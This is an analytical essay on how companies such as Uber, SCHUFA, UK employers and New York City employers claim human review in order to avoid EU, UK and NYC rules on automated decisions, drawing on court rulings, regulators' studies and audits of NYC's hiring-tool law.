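A company can avoid a ban on certain automated decisions about people by claiming human involvement, much as a publisher avoids having to label an AI-written article by claiming human review. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involved.

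The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right amounts to a ban, which companies must obey even if nobody invokes it. A company may still take a solely automated decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. The company must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

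None of these requirements apply if a human took the decision, so the word "solely" gives companies a strong reason to claim human review. Two courts have made it harder to avoid the requirements by adding the kind of nominal human reviewer Green warned about. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked Uber to prove what its reviewers did, and the Court of Justice held that a decision can occur before any human sees the case.

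### Uber's two reviewers

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers whom it accused of fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to find out what data and reasoning lay behind the closures. Uber told the court that its software flagged possible fraud and that two members of a risk team then decided under internal protocols, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati. Both had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling.

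In that ruling, the district court accepted that these were human decisions. The Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, it held that Uber had not shown that the review was more than a symbolic act. The risk team worked in Kraków and had no personal contact with the drivers, and Uber gave the court no examples or figures to show that the review was substantive.

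Both courts had similar descriptions of Uber's procedure. The district court thought it was enough that two employees had to agree, but the Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what they did before agreeing. The Court of Appeal's approach seems fairer, because Uber held all the records and the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply. The Court of Appeal also asked for more than what Baum and Laux call a gate. Uber's two employees were already a gate if no account was permanently closed without them.

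Uber could have reported how many flags the team had rejected and how long it spent on each. A few case files in which an employee had found an innocent explanation for a flag would have been better evidence than a rejection rate, because they would have shown what the reviewers looked at. Uber had some reason to withhold such files, because dishonest drivers might learn from them how to avoid detection. But the court held that trade secrets did not justify withholding what drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions.

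The ruling doesn't mean that Uber lied. The two employees presumably did approve the closures, and managers who knew the protocols may have sincerely believed that this was a real review. In the court's view, Uber's mistake was to think that such a review counted as meaningful human involvement.

Metikoš (2023), a legal scholar in Amsterdam, notes that the Court of Appeal granted most, but not all, of the drivers' requests for information in the Uber and Ola cases. When drivers complained that Uber had not complied with the ruling, it turned out to have told one of them enough about why the software had flagged him, but not two others. An Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). These penalties were for withholding explanations, so even after losing the case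 Uber had paid nothing for overstating human involvement.

### Ola, and decisions that nobody reviews

Ola, a competitor of Uber, had already lost on one point in 2021, when the district court ordered it to explain the logic of a fully automated decision to dock drivers' pay. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

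On appeal, the Ola dispute covered the allocation of trips, an earnings profile and the "fraud probability score" that Ola gave each driver. According to WageIndicator, the court had to decide whether these significantly affected drivers and whether Ola could rely on an exception. A parallel appeal concerned how Uber matched drivers with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings. The drivers mostly won, and the court recognised their right to meaningful information about the logic of matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing, according to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*, an announcement by the University of Amsterdam's information law institute.

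A company that matches thousands of drivers with passengers every minute can't plausibly claim that a person considers each match. Its best defence is that a single trip is too trivial to count as a significant decision. That argument is reasonable for one trip but much weaker for a year of them. In 2026 a Dutch foundation brought a collective action against Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises the claim that Uber allocates trips and sets pay without human involvement and that no exception applies. The foundation's economists estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing €7,508 a year on average. The estimate is preliminary, one side paid for it, and the data came from access requests, so the drivers in it may not be typical.

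### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling drivers enough about them. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has since stopped the practices and appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

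The Dutch regulator found that computers had permanently closed some Uber drivers' accounts because of low customer ratings. Uber denied ever automating permanent closures, according to Sterling's Reuters article *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Both may be sincere. If an employee chose the minimum rating and software closed every account below it, Uber might say that the employee decided, while the regulator would say that nobody had considered the individual driver. Uber could help its case by showing who looked at each account and when.

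Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had closed only 126 accounts in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the other years and the temporary suspensions, which the regulator also counted. Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, but a driver who depends on the app earns nothing from it while suspended.

*Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator CNIL, lists the breaches as temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent suspensions for low ratings. It says these decisions involved a "complete absence of human intervention". The list omits permanent closures for fraud, the kind that the Court of Appeal had considered in 2023. The regulator may have chosen the cases that were easiest to prove. But if that is how regulators choose cases, a token reviewer still protects a company from the largest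 fines, even though it would not convince a court.

### SCHUFA and the bank that makes the decision

Uber's reviewers worked for Uber, whereas SCHUFA, a German credit agency, said that people at other companies made the decisions. SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan and sells it to lenders. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

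The regional data protection authority sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision. On 7 December 2023 it answered that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Its reasoning went through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
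2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score, so this was not in dispute.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a consumer with too low a score was refused a bank loan in almost all cases.

The Court also worried that the rule could be circumvented. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't have the information. Under the Court's interpretation, SCHUFA's own calculation must fall under one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German law that might have provided one.

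Calling an estimate a decision is somewhat odd, because the bank chooses the cut-off, knows the applicant's income and can lend to whomever it likes. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, observes that a score was less clearly a decision than a refusal of credit was, and that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. But the ruling does address the practical problem that a bank clerk who approves a refusal can neither explain nor correct the score.

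SCHUFA's statement that its partners decide may therefore be true without settling the matter, which depends on how the partners use the score. This is hard to establish from refusal rates alone. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications with scores below the cut-off and refuse 950 of them. At the first bank, 900 of the applicants also fail an income check. The bank refuses all 900, along with 50 of the 100 who have only the score against them. At the second bank, 100 applicants fail the income check. The bank refuses all 100, along with 850 (94%) of the 900 who have only the score against them. Both banks refuse 95% overall, but the second refuses far more applicants because of the score alone. An investigator needs to look at the applicants whose score and other circumstances would lead to different decisions.

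The same score could therefore be an automated decision when SCHUFA sends it to the second bank but only an input when it goes to the first. A scorer has little reason to find out which kind of bank it is supplying. It might ask its customers to confirm in writing that they never rely heavily on the score, and they would have good reason to sign because they want to keep buying it. Such letters would be weak evidence of how customers use the score, much as a written policy that managers review every case is weak evidence that they do.

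The reasoning probably applies beyond credit scoring. If an employer rejects nearly everyone who gets a low score from a recruitment company's software, the recruitment company may itself be making automated decisions, whatever the employer's managers do afterwards.

### Providers that classify their own systems

The EU's AI Act also makes duties depend on the human part, but it leaves the first judgment to the company that develops the system, which the Act calls the provider. This is self-classification, an organisation's own decision on whether a law applies to its system. The Act lists uses that are normally high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a system on the list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must do at least one of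 four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment

A program that converts CVs to a common format would probably not count as high-risk. One that ranks the applicants would, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work or whether they will repay a loan. The Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's scoring as profiling, so a credit agency can't avoid the high-risk rules by saying that its software only prepares a lender's assessment.

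A provider that relies on Article 6(3) has to document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, and show the document to a national authority that asks for it. The Act as passed in 2024 also requires the provider to register itself and the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping this registration requirement, but it appears to have survived in the amendments that negotiators provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Because the high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027, there is little experience yet of how providers will classify their own systems.

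Registration lets outsiders, such as competitors or journalists, see which providers claim the exemption and start investigating, but it doesn't show whether a claim is right. The provider makes its assessment before anybody uses the system, whereas the SCHUFA judgment depended on what lenders did with the score. A provider may sincerely describe its program as preparation for a human assessment and never learn that its customers' staff accept every suggestion.

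The Act treats this provider differently from a dishonest one. An authority that disagrees with the classification can order the provider to make the system comply with the high-risk rules. If the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules, it also faces a fine.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In the same November 2025 package, called the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The main change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. At present, a regulator might call the automation unnecessary because an employee could have decided.

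The proposal is still a long way from becoming law, and Article 22 keeps its original wording in the meantime. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change. The governments then disagreed about the whole package, and in the summer they took it off the agenda of a meeting that was due to approve it, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported that the European Parliament still had no position four days later, so negotiations between the two could not begin.

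A looser test could make companies more honest about automation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender would lose €100,000 a year if people had to decide every loan, and that the safeguards for automated decisions would cost it €20,000. Falsely claiming human review would save the lender €100,000 if the law bans it from automating, but only €20,000 if the law lets it automate with safeguards. Customers would also benefit, because a person who knows that a computer refused them can demand that a human look at the case, while a customer whose application went to a token reviewer would first have to prove that the review was a sham.

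Opponents include EDRi (2026), which argues that the change would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, which says the Commission wants to abandon the general ban. This is somewhat overstated, since the proposal would still allow solely automated decisions only in the same three situations. But their concern is well founded for people who have little choice about the contract. Uber could argue that automatic suspensions are necessary for its contracts with drivers, and a driver would then have to contest each suspension after losing the income.

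Whether companies become more candid also depends on how easily people can check what they say. The Uber drivers used requests for their own data to challenge the company. In *Digitaler Omnibus*, Turki (2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study's conclusion that the package would weaken employees' data protection rights, and warns that misuse of data at work could become harder to uncover. If workers can get fewer records, a company that falsely claims human review is less likely to be caught, even though it also has less to gain from the claim.

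New wording might also change less than either side expects. Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog that criticises the GDPR's broad reach, argues that the regulators who have interpreted the regulation broadly would read any new exemptions narrowly. The UK has already relaxed its version of Article 22, and its regulator has asked employers how much their managers do.

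## UK employers who said their managers made the hiring decisions

Since 5 February 2026, British employers have been free to let software reject most job applicants by itself, as long as they tell the applicants and let them challenge the result. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and made "no meaningful human involvement" the test of a solely automated decision. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes scoring an applicant's suitability.

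If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, as rejecting a job application can, the employer must have safeguards that allow the applicant to:

- get information about the decision
- make representations about it
- have a person at the company intervene
- contest it

An employer no longer has to fit such a decision into one of the three exceptions in the old Article 22. It can now rely on its own legitimate interests, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). If the decision uses special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion, the employer needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with either contractual necessity or legal authority.

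Because human involvement must be "meaningful", employers face a much stricter test than the intelligence services, whose decisions the same Act treats as automated only if no human has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An intelligence officer who never opens a file still keeps the decision from counting as automated if she could have stepped in, but a hiring manager who never opens an application does not. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify what counts as meaningful involvement. These could give employers more certainty, but a minister could also use them to declare a one-click approval meaningful.

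### Red, amber and green

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, its study of hiring, on 31 March 2026. More than 30 employers volunteered to discuss their use of automation for the study between March 2025 and January 2026. They used software to score CVs, written answers, personality tests and video interviews, mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate and other early-career schemes. One company received about 10,000 applications for 100 places.

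Most of the employers described their tools as decision support. Managers had to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand who went through to the next stage. In the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO concludes that the employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO also often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring applicants.

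In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. She was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green applicants, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Even though she clicked on every red rejection, the ICO counts them as solely automated.

The same hiring round can therefore involve a human decision for one applicant and an automated decision for another. The applicants who get no human attention are mostly those the employer rejects, who most need the safeguards. The manager can still sincerely say that she reads applications, because she spends hours reading the green ones.

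She also has little chance to discover that the scores are wrong, because she never meets the red applicants who would have done as well as the green ones. According to *Key findings*, the employers told the ICO that automation improved performance in the final stages of recruitment and helped them keep staff, because the early filtering had picked the "right" candidates. They may be right, but they could only observe the people the software had let through.

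The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through every applicant's score, profile and answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides. Her decisions fall outside the rules on automated decisions.

Some rejections fall outside the rules even though no human sees them. Many application forms begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. The ICO does not regard the resulting automatic rejection as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anyone. This is reasonable for the right to work, but it should not extend to a minimum score, even if an employer describes the minimum as a rule that a human chose, because the software has to evaluate the applicant to produce the score.

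### The limits of the study

The ICO calls its findings a snapshot and stresses that the work was neither an audit nor an investigation. It did not name employers or tools, and it mostly uses words such as "most" and "many" instead of counts. It examined employers' procedures but not what happened to applicants, so the study does not show how many suitable people the software rejected or whether a careful reviewer would have reversed those rejections.

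Employers also took part voluntarily, and those that knew their human review was a sham had good reason to decline. Deliberate overstatement may therefore be more common among employers that the ICO never spoke to. Some companies it approached said they had stopped using automated recruitment because they no longer needed it. This may well be true, but it would also have been a convenient way to avoid further questions.

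### What surveys of employers can't measure

In the government survey, 1% of UK businesses reported automated decision-making, but 10% of those with at least 250 employees did. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO inferred that truly automated decisions are rare because the label "decision support" is popular. Its recruitment study, published the same month, gives strong reason to doubt this, because most of the employers the ICO spoke to had used that label and the evidence suggested they were wrong.

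People also mean different things by "automated decision-making". The ICO cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 55% of AI applications at financial firms involved automated decision-making, but says only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. Under the statutory test, a decision with meaningful human involvement doesn't count as automated, so either the firms used a broader definition, or people took some part in nearly all of those decisions without being meaningfully involved.

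The ICO reports that 37% of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals surveyed by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, said they automated rejections entirely. That is far higher than the government's figure of 1%, but the two aren't directly comparable because Zinc asked people who work in hiring, whereas the government asked businesses of every kind. Some of Zinc's respondents may also have meant only that software sends the rejection emails. But people may answer more candidly when a survey asks about a task than when it asks whether they do something the law regulates.

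In the survey, 84% of businesses using AI say they check its outputs, but this could mean checking only some of them. Suppose an employer's software marks 200 applicants green, 300 amber and 500 red, and managers read all the green applications, half the amber ones and none of the red ones. The employer can truthfully say that it checks outputs, and could probably call the checking significant, even though 650 of the 1,000 applicants had no human review. The survey result would be the same if every business in the 84% worked like this.

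The survey counts businesses, but the legal test applies to each decision. A better question would be what share of rejected applications somebody opened and read. Many employers probably couldn't answer without checking their software's records, and learning that they couldn't would also be useful.

### Evasion or honest misunderstanding

The employers benefited from calling their tools decision support, because it meant they did not have to provide the safeguards. They also had some warning that they might be wrong, since the ICO had long said in its guidance that a token gesture or rubber stamp was not enough human involvement. A large employer with a legal department could have been expected to know this. The employers had also bought the tools to save time, so they can't have been very surprised that managers stopped reading applications.

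But the evidence for honest misunderstanding is stronger. The employers took part voluntarily and gave the regulator the evidence that contradicted them. The manager in the red, amber and green case had been taught to review everyone, so the people who wrote her training may have believed that she did. Suppliers may have contributed to the mistake, since many had not designed or marketed their tools to make decisions. The ICO acknowledges in its impact assessment that organisations can be unsure what counts as a decision or as meaningful human involvement.

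Many of these employers also had little to gain from evasion. The ICO found that they had not set up the safeguards for automated decisions because they didn't think they were making any, but many already had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision and asking for a person to intervene. Those employers mainly still needed to tell applicants that software might reject them, and how the software worked. It seems unlikely that many would have invented a human reviewer just to avoid that.

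Most of these employers probably believed what they said, but an employer has little reason to check whether a belief that benefits it is wrong. To find out whether managers really decide, it would need to have an uncomfortable conversation with a manager who has 500 applications to get through by Friday and who also has a reason to say she reads them all.

### Whether permission makes employers more candid

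The new Act changed the rules "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the regulator (the ICO), quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The ICO considers consent and contract unlikely to be an appropriate basis for using applicants' data in most recruitment, so under the old rule it was often easier to claim human review. Employers now gain less by falsely claiming human review, as lenders would under the proposed change to the EU's Article 22, but how much less depends on what the safeguards cost.

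In a hypothetical example, an employer receives 10,000 applications and its software marks 9,000 of them red. Managers read only the other 1,000. Reading the red ones at five minutes each would take 750 hours and cost £15,000 at £20 an hour. If the law bans automated rejections, the employer saves that £15,000 by falsely claiming that managers read every application instead of having them do it.

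If the law allows automated decisions with safeguards, the employer can tell applicants that software rejected them and deal with those who object. Suppose 3% of the 9,000 ask for a person to review their application, and each review takes 20 minutes. That is 90 hours of work, so at £20 an hour, falsely claiming that managers made the decisions saves only £1,800. If the expected penalty for overstating human involvement is £5,000, lying would save the employer money under the ban but not under the new rule.

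The result depends on how many people object. If a quarter of the rejected applicants asked for a human, the safeguards would cost as much as reading every application, and the false claim would save £15,000 again. Permission thus encourages candour most when few applicants use their rights. This gives an employer that admits to automation a reason to keep requests rare, for example by mentioning the right to human intervention in a long document that few applicants will read. Technology's Legal Edge warns that a brief mention hidden in a general privacy notice won't be enough.

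Employers can also overstate human involvement when an applicant challenges a decision. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires them to let applicants obtain "human intervention", but the article on safeguards does not repeat the word "meaningful". An employer could have a clerk confirm every challenged rejection in a few seconds and report that a human had reviewed it. The applicant would at least know that software had made the original decision. She could also add information that the software hadn't considered, which would make a careless reply easier to spot.

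Employers have other reasons to overstate human review, which apply whether or not the law permits automation. In a government survey cited by the ICO, 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input, so an employer may fear that disclosing automated decisions will put off good applicants. An employer that stops describing its tool as "decision support" may also seem to admit that it wrongly denied safeguards to everyone it rejected earlier.

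The incentive also remains strong where the tool uses special category data, because most employers would struggle to meet the stricter conditions. Some employers may not know that their tools use such data. When the ICO audited recruitment software, it found tools that inferred characteristics such as gender or ethnicity from names or the text of applications, and ethnicity is special category data even when it is inferred.

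Lawyers writing in Technology's Legal Edge expect many employers to choose the safeguards, because properly reviewing every applicant is often impractical when there are thousands. That would fit the argument for permissive rules, but it is only a forecast. The ICO's study can't test it because the conversations ended in January 2026, just before the new rule took effect. Parliament had passed the Act the previous June, so the employers could have known that automation would soon be easier to justify. But until February, any employer that admitted to automation might have been admitting to breaking the law.

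A rise in the 1% figure in a later survey wouldn't settle the question either, because more employers might be automating decisions, rather than more of them admitting to it. The regulator could learn more by going back to the same employers. If some had started telling applicants about automated rejections without changing what their managers do, the new rule would probably be part of the reason, though the regulator's attention might be too.

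### Guidance and enforcement so far

In its draft guidance, the ICO advises employers to record how the human took part in each decision. Such records could protect an honest employer if a rejected applicant later accuses it of rubber-stamping. But a log that only shows who clicked "reject" would look the same for the careful recruiter and the manager who glances at red applications.

The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, and the ICO scheduled the final version for winter 2026. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September with the same powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The guidance does not appear to be out yet. On 13 November, the Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on AI and automated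 decisions as forthcoming.

A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow, and the regulator will take it into account when enforcing the law. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator was also collecting evidence for the code about AI agents, which can carry out tasks on someone's behalf. This evidence may matter for hiring too, because an agent that sorts applications and writes to applicants would leave managers with even less to do.

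The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment*. The regulator does not seem to have fined any employer for wrongly claiming that managers made its hiring decisions. Instead, it wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about applicants, and they promised to act on its recommendations, according to Business News Wales' *ICO report highlights safeguards for automated decision making in hiring process*.

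The regulator had good reason to be lenient. Employers spoke fairly openly because they were not under investigation, and few would volunteer again if the regulator had fined those who came forward. But employers that stayed away have learned only that others received a letter. In the EU, the data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment for their 2027 coordinated enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

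The letters will also make it easier to tell misunderstanding from evasion. If the regulator visits one of the 16 organisations next year and finds managers still rejecting applicants rated red at a glance, the organisation will find it hard to argue that it thought this was decision support.

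## New York City's hiring law and employers' own decisions on whether it applies

British employers learned from a regulator's questions that what they called "decision support" was probably automated decision-making. In New York City, an employer that scores job applicants with software decides for itself whether the city's hiring law covers it. If the employer decides the law doesn't apply, it has nothing to file or publish.

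New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools. These are programs based on machine learning, statistics or AI that issue a score, classification or recommendation, and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. An employer that wants to use such a tool must:

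- get a bias audit from an independent auditor, and a new one every year
- publish a summary of the results on its website
- notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days in advance

The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The law also sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. An employer can keep using a tool with very biased results as long as it publishes them, though other discrimination laws still apply.

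The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines "substantially assist or replace". An employer does this if it uses the tool's output in any of three ways:

1. "to rely solely on a simplified output", such as a score or ranking, "with no other factors considered"
2. as one of several criteria, if the output is "weighted more than any other criterion in the set"
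3. "to overrule conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making"

Unlike the British test, which depends on what the reviewer did, New York's depends on how much the score counted. A manager who studies every application but gives the score the most weight has made a human decision under UK law, yet in New York her employer needs a bias audit. The law also covers early screening. In one of the department's examples, an employer needs an audit for a tool that only filters CVs and plays no part in the final choice.

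### Two employers with the same tool

Suppose two employers lease the same CV-scoring program. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, experience 30% and education 30%, so the law applies. The second weights all three equally, so no criterion outweighs the others and the law doesn't apply. An applicant who sends both employers the same CV gets the same score from each, but only the first has to tell her about it.

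The first employer could escape the law without changing how it hires by describing experience and education as a single criterion, "background", worth 60%. The score would then no longer be the most heavily weighted criterion. The rule doesn't define "criterion", so it is hard to say which description is right.

A criterion's stated weight may also differ from its actual effect on the ranking. Suppose the second employer rates everyone from 0 to 100 on all three criteria. Most applicants are new graduates, whose ratings for experience and education fall between 70 and 75, while the program's scores range from 20 to 90. Among these applicants, experience and education together can change the total by at most 3.3 points, but the program's score can change it by 23.3. The score largely decides the ranking, even though a personnel director who says all three criteria count equally is describing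 the formula accurately.

Many managers probably use no formula. A manager who looks at the score, reads the application and forms an overall impression can't say what percentage the score contributed. Her employer has to guess, and guessing low saves it money. If she, like the manager in the UK study, never opens the low-scoring applications, the employer relies solely on the score for those applicants, regardless of its policy.

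The wording was controversial before the city adopted it. *Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts and on 46 public comments on the draft rule. In the comments, civil society groups often asked the city to drop "substantially assist" because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the phrase, and the city kept it. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

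These witnesses aren't neutral. Auditors earn more if more employers need audits, and some of the researchers had signed comments supporting the civil society side. Employers also have a reasonable case for a narrow rule, since a yearly audit seems excessive for a score that hardly affects anyone's chances. But the critics were right about the problem researchers had when they tried to find out who was complying.

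### What a missing audit means

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

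The researchers list seven possible explanations for a missing document, and they don't claim that the missing documents amount to mass disobedience. The employer may have no such tool, or it may have one and have decided that the law doesn't cover it. It may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. It may also have complied in a way the students missed, by putting the audit on an obscure page or sending the notice only to applicants.

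An employer that uses a covered tool without publishing an audit breaks the law, even if it has never heard of the law. An employer that claims to be exempt breaks the law only if the claim is wrong, and an outsider can't check that without knowing how much the score counted in the company's decisions. The researchers call it "null compliance" when the public can't tell whether an employer that publishes no audit is breaking the law.

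The study is limited because it covered employers that hire Cornell graduates, the students didn't submit applications, and the searches took place only four months after enforcement began, so more employers may have published audits since. But a larger or later search would have the same problem as the Copyright Office's count of disclaimers, because nobody knows how many audits there should be. The problem is harder to solve here because an employer may have no record of how much a score influenced its managers.

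The researchers asked employers with the help of the magazine publisher Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law. That may be the most candid answer, and it shows that the law can change what employers do without leading to an audit.

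Some employers' public statements suggest confusion about the law. Several told applicants that they don't rely solely on automated tools, as if that meant the law didn't apply, but this addresses only the first part of the definition. They may have sincerely thought that "solely" was the test, as it is in the GDPR. Another employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law didn't cover its tool. It had some reason to add this, because publishing an audit without comment comes close to admitting that the tool's score counts for more than its managers' judgment.

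### What a bias audit measures

A bias audit compares how different groups fare. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members who move forward or receive a particular classification. Dividing that rate by the highest group rate gives the impact ratio. In the department's example, 48% of men and 47% of women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.98. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

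The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age or disability. It also doesn't examine whether anyone reviewed the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool recommends 50 of the men and 30 of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.6. The audit would report the same ratio whether managers read every application and agreed with every recommendation or read no applications at all.

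Suppose instead that the managers also advance 15 qualified women whom the tool rejected. The ratio among those who advance rises to 0.9, while the ratio among the tool's recommendations stays at 0.6. The rule seems to let an auditor use either ratio. Publishing both would at least show that the managers had changed the results, but the rule doesn't require this. Finding out whether people consider the scores would require an audit of the oversight itself.

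Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. American regulators treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so an employer that publishes one gives potential plaintiffs evidence. *Null Compliance* found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several also described clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The clients are unnamed and the auditors sell audits, but the published results are what one would expect if employers withhold bad ones.

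An employer whose hiring tool does badly in a bias audit can reduce the weight given to the tool's score until the law no longer applies. Applicants benefit if managers then pay less attention to the biased score. But if the employer only rewrites its policy, applicants are still judged by that score and lose the protection of the audit and the notice. The public can't tell from the employer's website which of these happened, because no audit results are posted in either case.

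Some published figures may be unreliable too. One auditor told the interviewers that a client with no data on gender had assumed its applicants were half men and half women, because the national population is. Another said it would be very easy to pick rows of data "that would give stellar results", though this auditor would not do so.

### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

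Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published bias audits. The department had taken their names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Both inspections therefore covered only employers that had published an audit. The 17 potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and where the results appeared. They are informative about employers that had accepted the law, but not about those that had declared themselves exempt.

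The department otherwise relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

Better call handling would help, but rejected applicants would still have little basis for a complaint, because they don't know whether a program scored them, let alone whether the score outweighed their experience. The department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It probably had seen none, but it had looked mostly where such evidence was unlikely to turn up.

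In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the department she then led was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap when the law passed. She favoured educating employers first. This is sensible for employers that misread the definition, but it does little about those that understand it and claim an exemption anyway.

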